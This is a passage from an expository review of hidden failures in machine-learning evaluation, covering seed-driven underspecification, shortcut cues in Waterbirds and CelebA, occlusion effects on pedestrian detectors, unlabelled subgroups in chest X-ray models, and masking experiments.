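Two of the cases in D'Amour and colleagues' paper concern medical models intended for real use. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in random starting values at the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. AUC varied more among the ten versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but in a statistical test that allowed for this, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.007. Two of the models also gave probabilities that were similarly reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. This is good evidence that the models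 really do behave differently, though it comes from only one unfamiliar camera.

The evidence in the second case is weaker. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. To find out how much of this was noise, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again. The results for types II, III and V were consistent with sampling noise (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). The variation for type IV, with 798 images, looked more systematic (p = 0.03). But when there is no real effect, at least one of four independent tests will give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

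Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 models and separately varied the starting values, the order of the data and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on individual cases, and starting values often caused the most disagreement. Their image experiments used ResNet-20, a tiny network by current standards.

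*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a clear case outside vision. Of several speech models trained with different seeds, the one with the fewest errors on recordings from the training source made the most errors on Common Voice, a different collection. The standard deviation of the error rate between seeds was 1.1% of the average on the training-source recordings, which were easier, and 18.6% of the average on Common Voice.

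Bigger models may be more consistent. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, found that higher-capacity models can be more accurate and more stable in their predictions. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two BiT models disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 16.0% for two ResNets. But BiT's accuracy on low-contrast images still varied by nearly two points between versions.

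Retraining a model can reveal a fault only if some copies have it and others don't. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a fault that the training data reward, and give the example of a skin-cancer model that relied on ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink helped predict the label. Training for accuracy favors the use of such a cue in every copy, so comparing the copies may not reveal the fault.

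### Birds on the wrong background

To study shortcuts that training rewards, researchers build datasets with a known misleading cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called Waterbirds, which pastes birds from photographs onto pictures of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear on the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the training images as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly.

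Their other image dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity faces. The model has to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading cue is sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the training set also has 66,874 dark-haired men and 22,880 blond women. Most of the women are dark-haired too, so sex alone is a poor predictor of hair colour. But a model that called every man dark-haired would be right about 98% of men, and its errors on blond men would lower its average accuracy by less than one point.

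Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on both datasets and measured each model's average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of label and cue the model handles worst. With standard training, the Waterbirds model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, and the CelebA model scored 94.8% and 41.1%. Both models classified almost every training image correctly, even in the rare groups, but they hadn't learned a rule that worked on new images from those groups.

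The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training images, so it estimates accuracy on a test set from the same source. A model that used only the background would score 95%, so an average of 97.3% is only 2.3 points higher.

They also tried a method called group DRO, which trains against the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

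Here θ is the model's parameters and P_g is the distribution of images in group g. The method needs a group label on every training image. Its results depended heavily on measures that keep a model from fitting the training set perfectly, such as strongly penalizing large parameters or stopping training early.

| Dataset and training | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
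|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stop | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, default | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stop | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Two Waterbirds models have average accuracies of 93.8% and 93.2%, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 79 points. Anyone who chose by average accuracy would pick the model that gets 6.7% on its worst group. The two models were trained with different methods, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense, but average accuracy is just as poor a guide to worst-group accuracy.

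Both datasets are still widely used. *SAGE* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) each report average and worst-group accuracy on them. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, five standard training runs on Waterbirds gave a mean accuracy of 93.6% (standard deviation 0.4 points) and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% (standard deviation 3.3 points). Their average isn't comparable with the earlier 97.3% because it was computed on the test images without reweighting. A correction method that retrains the network's last layer on images balanced across the groups reached 90.7% on the worst group.

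Roder and Schweighofer also tested large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM 3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, the last two released in 2025. Some of the errors may come from the models not having learned which species count as waterbirds, since CLIP's overall accuracy was only 60.0%. There is better evidence that the background caused errors in Qwen3-VL, because its performance fell significantly when the instruction to ignore the background was left out. On another dataset, with four dog breeds in varied scenery, CLIP did well, with worst-group accuracies between 79.6% and 92.4%.

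### When bird and background always match

Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match. Roder and Schweighofer removed them and trained again. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% with standard training, and from 90.7% to 15.1% with the last-layer correction, because it had no mismatched images left to balance. They also compared two versions of standard training, one of which altered the training images at random much more heavily. The two versions had comparable accuracy on validation images, but their worst-group accuracies were 33.4% and 15.9%.

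Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the same situation with DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision model. They built their own version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds, each on its matching background. As with the stars and moons, a model could match the labels, both in training and on a test set from the same source, by using either the bird or the background. They therefore tested on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Standard training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst group.

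The extra information they supplied was 128 images: 64 birds, each on land and on water, with no labels for the type of bird. DINOv2 turns an image into a list of 384 numbers, z. Fel and colleagues subtracted the list for each bird on land from the list for the same bird on water, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction v along which the list moves when only the background changes. They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In its simplest form it is

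$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\big],$$

where s(z) is the model's output score and λ sets the penalty's strength. The expression in angle brackets measures how fast the output changes as z moves in the background direction, so the penalty pushes the model towards answers that stay the same when the background changes. Another version replaces an image's value along v with another image's, much as Fisher and colleagues' switch does with a feature.

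When the whole network could change during training, Fel and colleagues recomputed v every 100 steps. The penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. When they kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only a small classifier, all the penalties gave more than 94%. Each group has only 128 test images, so the Hoeffding margin is 12 points. The improvement is far larger than that, but the differences between penalties could easily be noise.

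Roder and Schweighofer marked which patches belonged to the bird in 287 images and trained a second network to find the bird in the rest. Their program then cut out the birds, filled the holes left in the backgrounds, and pasted the birds onto other scenes. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2%, even with the 240 exceptions removed.

In both experiments, people decided that the background should not matter and provided images or markings that separated it from the bird. The amounts were small, which is encouraging, but the 64 pairs helped because they varied the background, which was the shortcut. If the shortcut had been the photograph's sharpness, pairs that differed only in background would not have provided a direction for it.

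### Finding the cue behind a difference

The retraining experiments show that models with the same test score can behave differently under stress, but none identifies the cue responsible for the difference. Some of the 50 ResNets did better on pixelated images, possibly because they relied more on overall shape, less on fine texture, or on a cue nobody has named. The retinal models may have differed in how they used colour, sharpness or the edge of the picture.

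Models can also agree for different reasons, so matching answers don't show that they use the same features. Teney and colleagues trained several models to respond to different features of the same photographs. Three of them gave identical answers to most questions about the pictures, but maps of their visual evidence highlighted different objects. Apicella and colleagues also compared maps for pairs of models that gave the same image the same label, and found signs that models of similar accuracy may use different features. They caution that such maps don't prove what causes a model's output.

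A low worst-group score is more helpful for identifying the cue a model uses, though how much it helps depends on how the groups differ. In Fel and colleagues' test set, the same bird appears on both backgrounds, so if the answer changes, the new background or some trace of the pasting must be responsible. CelebA has no such pairs. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, shade of blond or lighting, and annotators may have labelled the men less consistently. A model could therefore do badly on blond men without using any feature of the face that indicates sex. Retrained pedestrian detectors would pose the same problem. If their miss rates matched in one city and diverged in another, the cause could be hidden legs, but it could just as well be winter coats or a different camera.

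## Breaking test results down by body region and other attributes

A team that suspects its detector misses pedestrians because their legs are hidden can start with the test images it already has, if someone has recorded which parts of each pedestrian are visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran their eight detectors on EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images, and had such records for 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. The records cover 17 points on each body, from the nose to the ankles.

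### Seventeen joints and eight detectors

For each of the 17 points, which the study calls joints, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared the miss rate (MR) for pedestrians with that joint hidden and pedestrians with it visible:

$$\text{gap}_j=\text{MR}(\text{joint }j\text{ hidden})-\text{MR}(\text{joint }j\text{ visible}).$$

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The gap averaged 21.1 percentage points for the hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose.

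With almost 200,000 pedestrians, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂:

$$h=2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right).$$

Cohen's h gives more weight to differences between percentages near 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 6% gives h ≈ 0.29, while a rise from 45% to 50% gives 0.10. The average h was about 0.55 for ankles and knees, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the eyes, ears and nose.

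The averages conceal large differences between detectors:

| Detector | Missed overall | Left-ankle gap | Left-shoulder gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 points | 5.2 points |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 32.9 | 13.7 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians | 22.9% | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 | 15.7 |
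| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 | 15.5 |

YOLOv12-X misses fewer pedestrians than CSP, but its left-ankle gap is about twice as large. It is in fact the worse of the two on people whose left ankle is hidden. If a share s of left ankles is hidden, the miss rate for those people is

$$\text{MR}_{\text{hidden}}=\text{MR}+(1-s)\times\text{gap}.$$

Averaged over all the joints, s was 39.3%. If s is the same for the left ankle, YOLOv12-X misses about 39% of people whose left ankle is hidden and 6% of the rest, while CSP misses 35% and 19%. YOLOv12-X does worse than CSP on people with a hidden left ankle for any s below 61%, and even the most frequently hidden joints were hidden in only about half of the pedestrians. Anyone choosing between the two by overall miss rate would pick YOLOv12-X, even though it misses more of the people whose left ankle is hidden.

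This comparison isn't entirely fair because it uses the same confidence threshold for all detectors, and a score of 0.25 may mean different things for different detectors. It also ignores false alarms. But the pattern is the same at a threshold of 0.50, where YOLOv12-X has a lower overall miss rate than CSP (27.5% versus 35.8%) and a larger gap (39.0 points versus 24.0).

Khoshkdahan and colleagues observe that detectors with lower miss rates and more confident detections generally have smaller gaps. Across the eight detectors, the correlation between overall miss rate and left-ankle gap is 0.67, but it drops to 0.12 without Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a low overall miss rate limits how large the gap can be. If 39% of left ankles are hidden, a detector that misses 5.6% of all pedestrians cannot have a gap above about 14 points.

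The overall score is also a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. Further training on street pedestrians cut YOLOv12-S's left-ankle gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but the model's overall miss rate at this threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

### Had any of the detectors seen the test images?

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested on the combined training and validation images of EuroCity Persons because annotations for its official test images are not available. A detector trained on EuroCity Persons would therefore have had an unfair advantage. The paper describes the five specialised pedestrian detectors as pre-trained on CityPersons, a different dataset, and the general YOLO models as trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

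The main concern is Cascade R-CNN, which did best by a wide margin. It comes from Pedestron, a software collection by Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, describes training detectors in stages on several datasets. A copy of the collection's code page, CVML's *Pedestron*, lists one Cascade model for CityPersons, with a miss rate of 7.5%, and a separate one for EuroCity Persons, with 4.4%. Hasan and colleagues report 11.2% on CityPersons for the ordinary version trained on that dataset, so the 7.5% model probably had extra training data. Those data may have included EuroCity Persons, in which case familiarity would partly explain Cascade R-CNN's small gaps, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

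### Which part is hidden, and how much

A large difference in detection performance between people with visible ankles and people with hidden ankles does not prove that a detector relies on legs, because people whose ankles are hidden usually have other body parts hidden too.

How much of the body is hidden can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people who are less than a third hidden and 50% of everyone else, regardless of which body parts are hidden. Suppose also that 80% of people with hidden ankles are more than a third hidden, but only 10% of people with visible ankles are. The miss rate is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42% for hidden ankles and 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14% for visible ones. The gap is 28 points, larger than the average in the study, even though the detector has no special reliance on legs.

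The small gap for the head is just as hard to interpret. In the annotations, a joint counts as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so the eyes of someone walking away from the camera are hidden even if nothing stands in front of their head. Nearly half of all eyes were hidden, while about 30% of the pedestrians faced away and another 31% were side-on. Detectors' miss rate was 3.3 points lower for people seen from behind than for people seen from the front. The 4.7-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how detectors would perform if a lamp post or an umbrella covered a person's head.

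To control for size, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. The results hardly changed, so distance is an unlikely explanation. However, they did not compare pedestrians with equal amounts of the body hidden.

The shoulder column in the table offers a partial check, since every detector was tested on the same pedestrians. CSP and YOLOv12-X have almost identical left-shoulder gaps, 13.6 and 13.7 points, but their left-ankle gaps are 16.8 and 32.9 points. If only the total amount hidden mattered, we would expect detectors with similar shoulder gaps to have similar ankle gaps. This suggests that YOLOv12-X depends more on the lower body than CSP does.

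Differences in annotation could also explain the gap. The EuroCity annotators estimated the full extent of a partly hidden person and drew the rectangle around all of it, while COCO's rectangles generally enclose only the visible part of an object. A detector trained on COCO may find someone behind a car and draw an accurate rectangle around the upper 45% of the body. That covers 0.45 of the annotated rectangle, below the 0.5 needed for a match, so it counts as a miss. Fine-tuning on CityPersons, whose rectangles cover the whole body, would correct this, and it did shrink the gap. But annotation can't fully explain the gap, because MGAN was trained on CityPersons and still has a gap of 31.8 points.

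The pose results are also consistent with detectors relying on legs, but they don't prove it. The study separated pedestrians whose legs were straight and close together, as is typical when standing still, from those whose legs were apart or bent, as is typical when walking. The miss rate was higher for pedestrians with their legs together, by 6.8 points on average and 12.1 points with YOLOv12-X. Open legs make a distinctive shape, so a detector that relies on legs should do worse when they are together. But people who stand still may also differ from walkers in other ways, such as standing in groups or next to street furniture.

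The obvious remedy is to compare people who have the same amount of the body hidden but different parts. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* did something like this for the head. It sorted 820 pedestrians into ten bands by how much of the body was hidden, from 0–9% to 90–99%, using a method adapted from the rule doctors use to estimate how much of a body is burned. Then it split them into 568 with visible heads and 252 with hidden heads, and ran three detectors on both groups. Detection declined in both groups as more of the body was hidden, and the study concludes that the detectors are not biased towards visible heads.

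That conclusion is too strong. A decline in both groups shows that the amount hidden matters whether or not the head is visible. Showing that the head doesn't matter would require comparing the two groups within each band, and the study reports no statistical test of that difference. With 252 people spread over ten bands, each band averages about 25 people, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 27 points on a miss rate. No one with a visible head was more than 90% hidden, so the top band allows no comparison. A moderate reliance on heads could easily have gone unnoticed.

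EuroCity Persons has enough pedestrians to test properly how hidden legs affect detection. A tester could take people who are, say, 40–50% hidden and compare those whose legs are hidden with those who have a similar area of the upper body hidden. Even well-matched groups would differ in what covers them, since cars hide legs and other people's shoulders hide torsos. Blanking out parts of the same picture avoids that problem but makes the images unnatural.

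### People left out of the headline score

Researchers have long broken down pedestrian detection results by how much of the body is hidden, but the usual headline score covers only the "reasonable" subset, which consists of people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Someone hidden from the waist down is roughly half visible, so a detector could miss every such person without affecting its headline score.

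Hasan and colleagues report separate results for the "reasonable" subset and a "heavy" one, in which 20–65% of the person is visible. The figures are miss rates averaged over nine settings, which range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. On EuroCity Persons, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 7.3% on the reasonable subset and YOLOv3, an older YOLO model, scored 8.5%. YOLOv3 did better on the heavy subset, scoring 37.0% compared with 52.0% for Faster R-CNN.

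Pixel height and visible share are crude measures of which pedestrians matter, though leaving out hard cases makes sense for some purposes. Feifel, Franke and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022) that a test should concentrate on people close to the car, and they show a pedestrian directly in front of a vehicle whom the "reasonable" rule ignores. They used outlines of every object to reclassify the pedestrians in the CityPersons validation set. Of 2,549 pedestrians, 348 were clearly visible and within about 22 metres, their estimate of the stopping distance at 30 km/h. Another 1,269 were clearly visible but farther away.

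They trained four detector designs eleven times each. The design with the lowest average miss rate on the reasonable subset (9.1%) also had the lowest on nearby people (3.8%), but the design with the highest on the reasonable subset (11.6%) had the second lowest on nearby people (4.5%). The changes in rank below first place are less certain than they look, because the confidence intervals for nearby people overlap and reflect only the variation between training runs. All 44 detectors were tested on the same 348 nearby people, and the Hoeffding margin on a single miss rate for a group that size is 7 points.

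### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Test results can be broken down by body joint, visible share and distance because someone recorded those attributes. In medicine, the attribute that matters is often missing from the records. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trace the term "hidden stratification" to work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in 2020, which showed that medical image models with high overall accuracy can fail on clinically important groups of patients.

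The classic case is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out when they treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" therefore show patients who already have a drain. A model can do well on those X-rays by recognising the tube, but it will then do worse on patients without one, who are still waiting for a diagnosis. The labels record only whether the lung has collapsed, so nobody can score the two groups separately until a radiologist marks which X-rays show a drain.

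Software can look for such groups without new labels. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this with a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They used a simplified version of a method called Domino. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and their captions, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers z, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. The heart model contributes its prediction ŷ. The software then sorts the images into clusters, treating the fit between an image and cluster j as

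$$P(j)\times P(z\mid j)\times P(\hat{y}\mid j)^{\gamma}.$$

The first factor is the cluster's share of the images, the second measures how typical the image's appearance is for that cluster, and the third measures how typical the model's prediction is. The exponent γ sets how much weight the prediction gets. Images in one cluster should therefore look alike and get similar predictions.

The software produced 15 clusters, each containing 223 to 4,354 test images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across the groups.

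Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the discovered groups expose larger gaps. They do, but partly because the clustering used the model's predictions. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity (the share of normal hearts correctly labelled normal) was 0.02, which means that the model had called nearly every image positive. Any group of positive calls will have a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0. The cluster's accuracy of 0.61 means that 61% of those calls were right, which a count of false positives would also have shown. Groups defined by age or sex don't depend on the model's predictions, so their definitions don't produce these extremes.

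The researchers made a more useful discovery when they noticed many pacemakers in a cluster with an accuracy of 0.76. They retrained the model with group DRO, the worst-group method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, using membership in this cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemaker annotations rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but there were only 200 such images, too few to rule out chance.

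Other clusters were hard to explain. Two clusters of X-rays taken from the side had similar recorded attributes but accuracies of 0.91 and 0.85. A doctor would have to look through the images to find out what separates them, and may find nothing. The clusters also depend on the model that supplies z. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps in accuracy were about as large, but the clusters were different and more of them were linked to lung disease.

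To check that the method finds real faults, the researchers planted two by adding bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, mostly those of patients with the disease, and training a new model on these images. The software then separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about either mark. An analysis that used information about only one of the marks missed the largest gaps.

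This is encouraging, but the marks had a strong effect by design. The test images came from the same altered X-ray collection as the training images, but Bissoto and colleagues had made each mark equally common among sick and healthy patients in the test set. If the marks had always accompanied the disease there, they would have helped the model answer correctly and the clusters would have revealed no errors, as with the network that told stars from moons by position.

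### Searching through named attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues handle unlabelled groups differently. With pedestrians, for example, they start from a list of attributes that a safety engineer would recognise and use software to fill in the labels.

1. The tester lists the attributes, such as age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and occlusion, and cuts every pedestrian out of the test images.
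2. CLIP compares each cut-out with short descriptions and assigns the best match for each attribute. Occlusion labels come from the dataset where it has them.
3. A person checks 60 cut-outs for each label to estimate how often CLIP is right.
4. A search program called SliceLine computes the error rate for every single attribute value and then for every pair, such as "dark clothing and occluded", and ranks the groups.
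5. The method repeats the ranking with error rates corrected for CLIP's mistakes, merges the two lists and discards groups whose labels are too poor to use.

SliceLine has to weigh a group's error rate against its size. With e for error rate, S for the group and D for the whole test set, the score is

$$\alpha\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|},$$

where α is 0.95. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%. A group with 5% of the pedestrians and an error rate of 30% scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A group with 1% of the pedestrians and an error rate of 40% scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 99 = −2.1, and so ranks far below it. Groups under 1% are excluded altogether. This protects against flukes, but it also means that the search would never report a fault confined to one pedestrian in a thousand.

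The correction in step 5 is needed because wrong labels blur the difference between groups. Let p be the share of CLIP's "hidden legs" labels that are right and q the same share for "visible legs". If the observed error rates are a for "hidden" and b for "visible", the corrected rate for people with hidden legs is

$$\frac{a\,q-b\,(1-p)}{p+q-1}.$$

If a detector misses 45% of people with hidden legs and 5% of the rest, and p = 0.7 and q = 0.95, the observed rates are 33% and 7%. From these, the formula gives (0.33 × 0.95 − 0.07 × 0.3) / 0.65 = 0.45, the true rate. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold, which is unsurprising, since a dark and blurry cut-out is hard for both models.

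They first tested the search on an artificial table with 200,000 rows, nine yes-or-no attributes and planted weaknesses. When the simulated labels were good, the method found nearly the same weak groups as a search with perfect labels. When the labels were poor, the uncorrected search missed many of them, while the merged list recovered most but also included some groups that weren't weak. The table contained no images, so this experiment tested the search and the correction but not the labelling.

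A test with photographs used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits with human labels to compare against. A general image classifier had to recognise each portrait as a person. It was right 94.4% of the time and often failed on people in hats, whom it tended to label as artifacts.

| Group | True error rate, from human labels | Observed with CLIP's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
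| Women in hats | 69% | 38% | 61% |
| Hat, no beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Hat, not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |

The corrected rates are closer to the truth in two rows and overshoot in the others, by as much as 18 points. The ranking was more accurate, with the six worst groups by human labels all among the method's top seven. Label noise also caused a false discovery. The uncorrected search put people with pale skin and hats at the top of its list, because CLIP is bad at judging pale skin. The method's quality check removed that group.

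Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the same portraits. Its top group held 11,726 images and contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, which suggests that Domino had mostly grouped errors together rather than people with something in common. The group's overlap with each of the five worst groups defined by human labels (shared images divided by the images in either group) was between 0.13 and 0.24. This comparison favours Gannamaneni and colleagues' own method, because the five groups come from the attributes they chose to search. A Domino group could be a real weakness that their list does not cover. They acknowledge this, but argue that a developer can do little with a group nobody can describe.

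On street scenes, the method found groups with much higher error rates than average. For a Faster R-CNN detector, the worst of its top five groups made up 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions. A model tested on railway images had a weakness related to age, and its worst group had a corrected error rate of 100%. That figure is doubtful because only about 42% of the people CLIP labelled as young in those images were actually young.

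### When the worst group is partly bad luck

The multiple-comparisons problem grows quickly when a search combines attributes. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 single groups and 144 pairs. A Hoeffding guarantee that covers all 162 groups at once replaces the 2 in the inequality with 324, which widens the margin for a group of 200 people from 9.6 to 14.8 percentage points. Combinations of three attributes would add another 672 groups, most of them smaller.

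Aslam and colleagues audited models that classify faces as male or female, grouping the faces by combinations of up to five attributes. The attributes included race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. On one dataset, a ResNet-50 classified 92.34% of all faces correctly but only 65.91% of those in its worst group. The audit excludes groups below a minimum size that the paper does not state. The worst group could have had as few as 44 faces, since 29 correct out of 44 is 65.91%.

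The 26-point gap probably overstates the model's weakness on a group this small. Suppose an audit covers 100 groups of 44 faces, and the model's true accuracy is 92.34% on all of them. The worst group will typically have eight errors, for an accuracy of 82%, so picking that group produces a gap of about ten points by chance alone. But chance would almost never produce 15 errors in a group of 44, so the model probably does have some weakness there.

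The same problem affects claims of improvement. After one form of retraining, the accuracy of the worst group rose to 74.19%, which could mean as few as 23 correct out of 31. The worst groups before and after retraining were probably different people, so the rise doesn't show how much the original group gained.

The standard way to remove the bias from picking the worst group is to find the groups on one set of images and measure them on another. Bissoto and colleagues formed their clusters on 22,263 validation images and computed accuracy on 22,281 test images, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Estimates for small groups remain imprecise, though: with 44 new faces the margin of error would still be 20 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 740 faces with the same combination of attributes.

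## Hiding part of the image to measure reliance

If a tester covers the legs of every pedestrian in the test set and changes nothing else, any change in the detector's output comes from the covering.

### What two masks can tell apart

The usual procedure needs three scores. The tester scores the model on the unaltered images, masks a chosen region in every image and scores it again, then keeps only that region, masks everything else and scores it a third time. The four rules from the two-cue example, which tied at 100% on every ordinary test set, now give four different results:

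| Rule | Pedestrians found, unaltered | Legs masked | Only legs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Legs rule | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both-cues rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Either-cue rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who masked only the legs couldn't distinguish the legs rule from the both-cues rule, or the head rule from the either-cue rule. The either-cue rule does use the legs, but masking them doesn't change its score because the head is still visible. When regions carry redundant information, an unchanged score shows that the model doesn't need the masked region, but the model may still use it. If the concern is detecting a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, it's enough to know that the model doesn't need the legs. But a misleading cue, such as a hospital's text marker on an X-ray, may still cause errors in a model that doesn't need it.

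When masking the legs lowers a detector's score, the drop has to be compared with the drop expected for any detector. A second detector, trained on images without legs, provides a baseline. Suppose it finds 90% of the people whose legs are masked and the original finds 60%. The rest of the image was then enough to find at least 90%, so the original relied on legs more than it needed to. The second detector's score alone is not enough to judge the original, which may have learned to use other cues.

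### Half a pedestrian

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, used a design close to this one. They trained three copies of a small YOLO detector on KITTI, a collection of street images taken from a car. They trained one copy to draw a rectangle around the whole pedestrian, one around the upper half and one around the lower half. In the test images, they pasted either a package over each pedestrian's upper body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over the legs. They also turned the images grey in some tests.

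Their score is mean average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test images | Full-body detector | Upper-half detector | Lower-half detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Package over the upper body | 0.791 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Wall over the legs | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.638 |
| Grey, nothing covered | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

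With the legs hidden, the full-body detector scores 0.817, close to the 0.823 of the detector trained to find upper halves. With the upper body hidden, it scores 0.791, close to the 0.787 of the detector trained to find lower halves. By this comparison, it doesn't rely unduly on either half and behaves much like the either-cue rule. The comparison is imperfect because the training images showed whole people for all three detectors, and only the rectangles differed.

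Hiding the upper body impaired detection more than hiding the legs. The full-body detector stopped detecting the person, or its confidence fell by more than 50 points, in 8.3% of frames when a package hid the upper body and 1.0% when a wall hid the legs. The breakdown by joint on EuroCity Persons suggested the opposite, but it covered other detectors and did not isolate the legs.

The grey images hide no part of anybody, yet they lowered the full-body detector's score by 0.060, and it lost 14.3% of frames. Covering the legs with the wall lowered the score slightly less, by 0.057. Some loss on the grey images is reasonable because colour is information too, but an unfamiliar-looking image can by itself cause a drop as large as the one from covering the legs.

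I would not draw conclusions from small differences in these numbers, because only 314 test images contained pedestrians and one result is very odd.

When Henriksson and colleagues combined the package with grey images, the upper-half detector's score rose from 0.584 to 0.768, although its average confidence fell from 0.532 to 0.403. Removing colour seems unlikely to help a detector find an upper body behind a package.

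### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, masked chest X-rays in the same spirit. They took 93,203 images from a collection called PadChest, with lung outlines drawn by a separate program, and trained networks to recognise five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and two kinds of lung collapse. They made five versions of every image:

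- the full image;
- the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

For each version, they trained five networks, leaving out a different fifth of the training data each time, and tested every network on all five versions of the test images.
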